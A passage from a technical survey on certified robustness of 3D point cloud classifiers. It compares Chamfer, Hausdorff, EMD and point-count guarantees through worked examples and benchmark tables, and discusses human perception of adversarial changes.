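The same construction rules out a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant. If a class score had a finite Lipschitz constant under the Chamfer distance, any two clouds that share a point would need the same score, because a third cloud can be made arbitrarily close to both. Two clouds that share no point would also need the same score, because a cloud containing one point from each shares a point with both. The score would therefore be the same for every cloud. This happens because the Chamfer distance does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

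A limit on the size of the changed cloud weakens these attacks. If the classifier rejects clouds of more than 10,240 points, the attacker can make only nine copies of the chair before adding the lamp, which gives a Chamfer distance of 0.03.

### Outliers, small shifts and changes in density

When the number of points is fixed at n, one possible route to a certificate is to separate the points that moved far from those that moved a little. If the Chamfer distance is at most r, the distances from each changed point to its nearest clean point add up to at most nr. At most nr/d of the changed points can therefore be farther than d from the clean cloud. The remaining distances are each at most d, so their squares add up to at most d × nr.

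The table applies this to 1,024 points and a budget of 0.01. The last column assumes that each remaining point has its own nearest original point.

| Threshold d | Most points farther than d | Largest Frobenius distance for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 512 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 204 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 1.01 |
| 0.33 | 31 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.20 |

At a threshold of 0.02, the small shifts fit within the smoothing radius of 0.465, but up to 512 points could be anywhere. Raising the threshold to 0.33 reduces the number of distant points to 31, which PointGuard certified in the earlier example, but the remaining shifts are then about four times the smoothing radius.

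The assumption behind the last column can also fail, because several changed points may have the same nearest original point. *GeoCD* gives this as a reason the Chamfer distance can lead to density imbalances, and mentions a density-aware version that penalises redundant points. Suppose 1,024 points evenly cover a sphere of radius 1, about 0.12 apart, and the attacker moves one point onto another on the far side. The moved point has a gap of 0, and its original position is 0.12 from the nearest remaining point. A budget of 0.01 allows 85 such moves, if the original positions of the moved points aren't next to each other.

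The spacing between the clean points limits how many points can move this way. Suppose the clean points are all at least s apart, and each changed point is assigned to its nearest clean point. If a clean point has no changed points assigned to it, they must all be at least s/2 away, since any closer point would have been assigned to it. The distances from each clean point to its nearest changed point add up to at most nr, so at most 2nr/s clean points can have none assigned. Each of the other clean points can be paired with one of the changed points assigned to it. This leaves at most 2nr/s changed points unpaired, and a certificate can treat them as arbitrary modifications.

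A Chamfer certificate for a fixed number of points must cover a few arbitrarily placed points, small shifts of all the others, and a limited number of points that move from one part of the object to another.

### What hierarchical smoothing covers

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness against an attacker who changes at most t rows of the input matrix, by a total Frobenius distance of at most ε. The method selects each row independently with probability q and adds Gaussian noise only to the selected rows. An extra column marks these rows for the base classifier.

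The proof considers which noisy matrices could come from both the clean and the changed input. If the method selects all t changed rows, which happens with probability qᵗ, noise hides the difference. Otherwise, at least one changed row appears without noise and reveals which input the matrix came from. In the worst case, the base classifier votes correctly on all such matrices from the clean input and wrongly on all those from the changed one. If p is the share of votes for the winning label and Δ = 1 − qᵗ, the label is safe when

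ε < σ × [ Φ⁻¹( (p − Δ) / (1 − Δ) ) − Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − Δ)) ) ].

With q = 0.85, σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, this gives a radius of 0.41 for one changed row, 0.25 for three and 0.07 for four. There is no certificate for five or more, because qᵗ falls below one half. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that no base classifier can overcome this limit.

The experiments with hierarchical smoothing covered images and graphs, but not point clouds. For images, the attacker could change up to three pixels by a total of 0.35. Hierarchical smoothing gave a better trade-off between clean and certified accuracy than either adding noise to every pixel or hiding whole pixels. Its advantage was greatest when few pixels changed by a lot.

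It can also handle the ten distant points. With q = 0.94 and p = 0.99, a total change of 3.16 needs σ of about 5.1. Noise that large moves the selected points far from the object, effectively deleting them and leaving about 61 usable points. The certificate then works much like PointGuard's.

If the attacker instead moves five points by 1 and each of the others by 0.005, the Chamfer distance is at most 0.0099, but all 1,024 rows change. q must then exceed 0.9993, so on average fewer than one row is left without noise, and the method is almost the same as ordinary Gaussian smoothing. Covering the total change of 2.24 would need σ of about 0.96, nearly the radius of the object. Hierarchical smoothing requires the rows outside the attacker's control to stay exactly the same, whereas a Chamfer budget allows every row to change slightly.

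A simple combination of smoothing and subsampling can cover this case. Add Gaussian noise to every point, draw a random subset of k points, classify it, and take a vote over many repetitions. Let h be the probability that a subset contains at least one of t arbitrarily changed points. Those points can reduce the winning share from p to no less than p − h. The ordinary smoothing bound then applies to the small shifts, so the label is safe if their Frobenius distance is less than

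σ × Φ⁻¹(p − h).

For k = 16, σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, if five points change arbitrarily, the certified radius for the others is 0.27. In the example, the others move by a total of 0.16, so the certificate covers the change.

The certificate does not cover every change with a Chamfer distance of 0.01. For example, it does not cover moving 100 points by 0.1 each. To find a radius that covers every way of dividing the budget, we can treat the nine largest shifts as arbitrary. If all the shifts add up to S and the largest remaining shift is g, the nine largest add up to at least 9g, so the rest add up to at most S − 9g. The squares of the remaining shifts then add up to at most g × (S − 9g), which never exceeds S²/36, so their Frobenius distance is at most S/6. With nine arbitrary points, the certified radius is 0.214, so S can be up to 1.28, an average shift of 0.00125 over 1,024 points.

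This EMD certificate is nearly three times as large as the 0.00045 from Gaussian smoothing alone, but it gives a Chamfer certificate only after an allowance for changes in density. The vote share of 0.99 is optimistic, because the network would see only 16 points, each displaced by about 0.35. Later work may already include something similar.

### What robust pooling covers

Robust pooling changes how the network merges the features of its points. In *Deep Declarative Networks* (2019), the pooled value of a feature minimises the total penalty for differing from the points' values. A quadratic penalty gives the mean, while penalties that grow more slowly reduce the influence of outliers. On ModelNet40 clouds with outliers, the robust versions were significantly more accurate than max or average pooling. *Robust Pooling through the Data Mode* (2021) puts a robust pooling step into PointNet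 and DGCNN, and identifies the usual pooling step as the main reason such networks fail on clouds with outliers. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) cites a finding that the points with the most influence under pooling are often corrupted outliers.

The benefit of mean pooling depends on the rest of the network. In *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* (2023), replacing max pooling with mean pooling cut the proposed network's error rate on corrupted clouds from 39.3% to 23.3% when its point embeddings were random. The same change raised the error rate of PCT, a transformer trained end to end, from 51.9% to 52.7%.

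These figures measure accuracy on particular corruptions, and a network can be accurate on those without having a useful certificate. Suppose a feature is near 0 for 513 points and near 1 for the other 511. Its mode, the most common value, is near 0, but changing two points can move the mode to near 1. Penalties that level off for distant values can cause similar jumps.

The median can jump too, but its movement is easy to bound for a given cloud. With an odd number of points, changing t of them arbitrarily moves the median by at most t places in the sorted list of feature values. If the other points move by at most d and the feature has Lipschitz constant L, their shifts add at most L × d to this movement. Points that change the density by moving elsewhere count towards t. This gives an interval for each pooled feature, which a verifier could use to bound the class scores. It is an open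 question whether the intervals would be narrow enough on real objects.

Mean pooling gives a more direct result, because it has an EMD certificate. Ten points that move by 1 each have an EMD of at most 0.0098, so distant points and small shifts are both affordable. To allow for density, use the pairing based on the spacing s. The paired points contribute at most r to the EMD together with the gaps of the unpaired ones. At most a share 2r/s of the points must also cross the clean object, a distance of at most 2 in a sphere of radius 1. Therefore

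EMD ≤ r × (1 + 4/s).

For points 0.12 apart, the factor is about 34. The earlier EMD radius of 0.15 would guarantee a Chamfer radius of 0.0044, about a hundred times the 0.000043 obtained from the Hausdorff certificate. That radius would cover moving four points by 1 each, or every point by 0.0044.

This Chamfer radius is hypothetical, because the EMD radius of 0.15 assumes score margins that no one has demonstrated on a trained network. The Chamfer radius also requires a fixed number of well-spaced points. With randomly sampled points, whose smallest spacing is typically about 0.003, the factor rises to more than 1,300 and the Chamfer radius falls to about 0.0001. A bound that counted the few close pairs separately would give a larger radius.

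## The guarantees compared on the same changes to one cloud

The certified sizes so far are hard to compare, because one is a correspondence distance of 0.465, another a Hausdorff distance of 0.044 and a third a count of 31 points. Applying the same changes to one cloud puts them side by side. Take 1,024 points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, with neighbours about 0.12 apart, and change them in six ways:

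- shuffle the rows;
- move every point by 0.01;
- move one point by 1, straight out from the surface;
- add 1,000 points, each 0.01 from an existing point;
- remove half the points evenly, so that every removed point has a surviving neighbour 0.12 away;
- redistribute the points, by sliding each one along the surface into the middle of a gap, about 0.07 away.

The calculations below are original except where they name a source.

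| Change | Frobenius | Correspondence | Hausdorff | Chamfer | Point count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows shuffled | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every point moved by 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,024 |
| One point moved by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1,000 points added | undefined | undefined | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| Half the points removed | undefined | undefined | 0.12 | 0.06 | 512 |
| Points redistributed | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1,024 |

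The last row of the table assumes that each point keeps its row in the matrix. If a scanner stored the new points in a different order, the Frobenius distance would rise to about 45 and the other figures would stay the same.

The spacing between points matters most in the last two rows. With 4,096 points, neighbours would be 0.06 apart, and the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances in both rows would halve. Uneven sampling increases the distances. The Hausdorff distance between two random samples is about 0.18 instead of 0.07.

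### Which certificate covers which change

The next table uses four certificates from the earlier examples. Gaussian smoothing gives a correspondence radius of 0.465, max pooling gives a Hausdorff radius of 0.044, and mean pooling gives an earth mover's distance (EMD) radius of 0.15. PointGuard, which votes over random subsets, allows up to 31 modified, 38 added or 97 deleted points. All four classifiers ignore the order of the points.

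| Change | Correspondence 0.465 | Hausdorff 0.044 | EMD 0.15 | Point count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows shuffled | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Every point moved by 0.01 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| One point moved by 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1,000 points added | no | yes | depends on where | no |
| Half the points removed | no | no | yes | no |
| Points redistributed | no | no | yes | no |

The EMD and Hausdorff radii are hypothetical, even though the EMD column looks best. Researchers have applied only the smoothing and counting methods to trained point cloud networks. Together, these methods cover the first three changes but none of the last three.

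Whether the EMD certificate covers the added points depends on where they go. If 1,000 of the original points get one new neighbour each, the EMD is about 0.01. If all the new points are placed around a single original point, almost half the cloud's mass is in one place, and the EMD is about 0.66. The Hausdorff distance is 0.01 in both cases.

The Hausdorff certificate would cover the even removal only if its radius exceeded 0.12. With 1,024 pooled features and the same Lipschitz constraints as before, that radius requires a margin of about 5.4 instead of 2. The pooled vectors of a chair and a lamp would then have to differ by about 0.24 in a typical feature.

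A change that no practical certificate covers may still be harmless. PointNet's accuracy barely fell when Qi and colleagues randomly deleted half the points in each cloud. The choice of points matters, though. In their work on shape attacks, Liu and colleagues removed nearly half the points from clean clouds, starting with outliers or with the points that most affected the scores. PointNet then misclassified more than 20% of the clouds.

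Mean pooling also gave a hypothetical Chamfer radius of 0.0044 for a fixed number of well-spaced points. This radius covers the shuffle and the single moved point, but not the shift of every point by 0.01.

### Which perturbation sets contain which

A certificate for one perturbation set also covers every set inside it. The six changes show why most of these inclusions hold in only one direction.

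| Every cloud within | also lies within | A change that breaks the converse |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance r | correspondence distance r | rows shuffled |
| correspondence distance r | Hausdorff distance r | every point moved by 0.01 |
| a shift of at most r per point | Hausdorff distance r | 1,000 points added |
| Hausdorff distance r | Chamfer distance r | one point moved by 1 |
| EMD r | Chamfer distance r | 1,000 points added around one point |

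A Hausdorff certificate of radius r therefore covers every change that moves each point by at most r, but a certificate for those changes doesn't cover every cloud within Hausdorff distance r, even if the attacker can't add points. For example, if two points of a cloud lie 0.01 apart, one of them can move a distance of 2, onto a point on the far side of the sphere, and the Hausdorff distance between the old and new clouds is only 0.01.

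Neither a count certificate nor a Frobenius certificate covers every change the other covers. Moving all 1,024 points by a millionth gives the maximum count but a tiny Frobenius distance. The Frobenius distance can be arbitrarily large even when only one point moves and the count is 1.

If all points must stay inside the unit sphere, an EMD certificate can cover every change that a count certificate covers. Replacing t of the 1,024 points then moves at most t/1,024 of the mass a distance of at most 2. For 31 points, the EMD is at most 0.061, well within the radius of 0.15. An EMD certificate with that radius for a trained network would therefore be very useful, if someone could prove one.

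### Whether a small distance means the same object

A certificate is desirable only if every cloud in its perturbation set should have the same label. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that the true label of a changed input is usually unknown. Experiments that define robustness by the true label instead of a distance therefore need simple artificial data or human participants. For changes other than reordering, a small distance is only a proxy for judging whether the object's label still applies.

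Hausdorff and Chamfer distances are a reasonable way to measure many everyday changes to a point cloud. Two scans of the same chair rarely have the same number of points, and their points are not listed in a common order, but both distances are still defined, and they stay small when sensor noise is slight.

But the point that moved by 1 barely increases the Chamfer distance, although anyone would notice it, and 1,000 points crowded around a single spot barely increase the Hausdorff distance.

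Losing a small part can also change what the object is. Suppose the handle of a mug has 20 of the 1,024 points, on average 0.15 and at most 0.3 from the body. An attacker turns the mug into a cup by moving each of these points to the nearest place on the body. This changes 20 points, with an EMD and a Chamfer distance of at most about 0.003 and a Hausdorff distance of at most about 0.3. The count certificate for 31 points and the EMD certificate of 0.15 both cover this change. If the task is to tell mugs from cups, a network with either guarantee for the mug must also classify the cup as a mug.

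The Hausdorff certificate of 0.044 allows the network's prediction to change when the handle is missing, but not when smaller parts are missing, such as keys that stand less than 0.044 above a keyboard. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better, and the right limit depends on which classes the network has to distinguish.

### What people notice

Papers on attacks usually use these distances to measure how visible a change is. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025), for example, measures geometric fidelity by Chamfer and Hausdorff distance and includes pictures of the attacked clouds. Measuring visibility by distance can't show whether changes with a small distance are hard to see, because it relies on that assumption.

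Wen and colleagues give a reason to doubt the assumption. In a photograph, the image's own patterns hide faint noise on the pixels. A point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge its shape mostly from depth and outline, and a few stray points make the outline look spiky.

They also ran the most relevant human study, in which 128 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants saw a clean cloud next to two attacked versions and chose the one that looked more similar to it. In 82.06% of 1,500 trials, participants preferred the cloud from GeoA³, the attack with Chamfer, Hausdorff and curvature terms, to the one from the point-moving attack by Xiang and colleagues, which limits only the l2 distance. This is good evidence that the choice of penalty affects what people see. But participants had to pick one, so both clouds may have looked obviously wrong, and nobody asked them what the object was.

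A more direct test would be to show people clean and altered clouds in random order. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) did this with twenty participants for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants altered clouds in the training data. The same design could be used to measure the Chamfer or Hausdorff distance at which people start to notice an adversarial change.

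Researchers disagree about whether people notice points that slide along the surface. Liu and colleagues designed their near-surface attack on the assumption that people don't. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) also attributes the visibility of attacks to points that leave the surface. But *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) says people easily notice the uneven spacing of points in GeoA³'s clouds. Its evidence is a handful of pictures, and it proposes a rival attack. People may well miss a small slide but notice a clump of points, though none of these three claims comes from a test with participants.

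Studies of ordinary distortions suggest that point-by-point scores are a poor guide to human judgement. *Objective Quality Assessment of Point Clouds Using Multi-scale Implicit Structural Similarity* (2026) compares an evenly thinned cloud with a noisy one. Their traditional point-to-point scores were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59 (higher is better), but people rated the thinned cloud 0.77 and the noisy one 0.42. The Chamfer distance may even reverse people's ranking. In the six-change table, the Chamfer distance for removing half the points evenly is six times that for moving every point by 0.01.

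In *Rethinking Metrics and Diffusion Architecture for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (2025), 15 participants ranked sets of five clouds, one real and four computer-generated, by how realistic they looked. Their rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 with those from a Chamfer-based measure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is weak evidence about attacks, because the study was small and badly generated clouds differ from attacked ones.

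### Noise and missing surfaces

The smoothing radius of 0.465 allows a uniform shift of 0.0145, or about 9 millimetres for a chair that fits in a sphere of radius 60 centimetres. Whether a real scanner's error stays within this limit depends on the scanner and its distance from the chair. This can't be checked on ModelNet40 because its clouds contain no sensor noise.

Simulated noise allows a rougher comparison. The benchmark in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* adds Gaussian noise to 1,024-point clouds in the unit sphere at five levels, from σ = 0.005 to 0.05 per coordinate. The table converts each level into upper bounds on the correspondence distance, the Hausdorff distance and the EMD.

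| σ of the noise | Frobenius distance | Largest shift of a point | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 1.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 1.66 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 2.77 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The smoothing radius of 0.465 covers only the lowest of the five noise levels. The largest radius that Schuchardt and colleagues certified, 0.8, covers the lowest two, and the hypothetical Hausdorff radius of 0.044 usually does too. The hypothetical EMD radius covers all five. A count certificate covers none, because the noise moves every point.

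A smoothed classifier can still handle random noise far larger than its certified radius. Its base network was trained on noise with σ = 0.2, and adding independent noise with σ = 0.05 raises the total σ only to √(0.2² + 0.05²), or about 0.206. The certified radius is much smaller because it has to hold in the worst direction, which random noise is very unlikely to match.

Ordinary networks also do worse on some other kinds of corruption than on noise. The benchmark tests its ten architectures on ModelNet40-C, a version of ModelNet40 with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. These are some of the average accuracies without special training.

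| Corruption | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.3% |
| Changed density, two kinds | 86.6% and 89.0% |
| Rotation | 82.0% |
| Extra points from upsampling | 75.3% |
| Occlusion | 43.4% |
| Simulated laser scan | 36.4% |
| Background points | 29.9% |

Robustness to the bottom three changes matters most for a deployed network. Occlusion and the simulated laser scan both remove whole stretches of surface. If a distant camera sees only the near half of the example sphere, 512 points disappear, as many as in the even removal, but the Hausdorff distance is about 1.4 instead of 0.12 and the Chamfer distance about 0.28 instead of 0.06. No certificate described so far comes close to covering that, and one that did would probably have to cover other objects as well. Count or EMD certificates are better suited to stray background points, provided there are few of them.

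Training improves accuracy on clouds with missing surfaces, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. In the benchmark, each network was retrained with an extra loss that keeps its feature vector similar when the cloud is rotated, noisy or partly hidden. Average accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on the simulated laser scan and 10.5 on occlusion, but fell by 1.4 on background points, which the training didn't include.

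### The trade-off between rotation and noise

The main experiment in the benchmark covers two collections of computer-drawn objects and three of real scans. It uses seven classes from the building scans and ten from each of the other collections, leaving out objects, such as bottles, that look the same when rotated. It adds noise to the clouds, rotates them by up to 120°, and hides the points that a randomly placed camera couldn't see. For each combination of network, collection and change, it tests between 217 and 740 clouds.

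The next table shows accuracies on ModelNet40. Each cloud is assigned the class whose average feature vector, computed from clean clouds, is closest to its own. RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv describe each point relative to axes computed from its neighbourhood, so rotating the object does not change these descriptions. The features of the two VN networks rotate with the object.

| Network | Clean | Rotated by 120° | Noise, σ = 0.05 |
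|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90% | 61% | 76% |
| PointNet++ | 89% | 77% | 48% |
| DGCNN | 94% | 67% | 85% |
| PointMLP | 91% | 86% | 58% |
| PointTransformer | 92% | 80% | 74% |
| RIConv | 91% | 90% | 44% |
| RIConv++ | 93% | 93% | 29% |
| RISurConv | 87% | 87% | 38% |
| VN-PointNet | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| VN-DGCNN | 87% | 87% | 72% |

RIConv++ loses no accuracy under rotation but more than two thirds of it under noise, while DGCNN shows nearly the opposite pattern. PointNet++ is an exception, because it has no built-in invariance to rotation and is still fragile under noise. On the building scans, its features changed more under noise than those of any other network.

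Noise probably lowers accuracy by tilting the cloud's main axes. The benchmark tests a related idea by aligning each cloud with its own main axes before passing it to an ordinary network. This removes the effect of rotation, but it lowers the average accuracy of the five ordinary networks from 68.3% to 52.7% under the strongest noise and from 91.3% to 73.7% on clean clouds. The drop on clean clouds is partly because the networks never trained on clouds aligned this way.

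This trade-off matters for certificates because extending a smoothing certificate to rotated copies requires a base network that ignores rotation but stays accurate under noise with σ of about 0.2, four times the strongest level in the benchmark. RIConv++ trained without noise would fail at that level. Adding the extra loss, which includes noisy copies, raised its accuracy at σ = 0.05 from about 30% to 83%, so much of its weakness comes from training rather than from rotation invariance. This doesn't always work, since the same training lowered RISurConv's clean accuracy from 89.2% to 75.3%.
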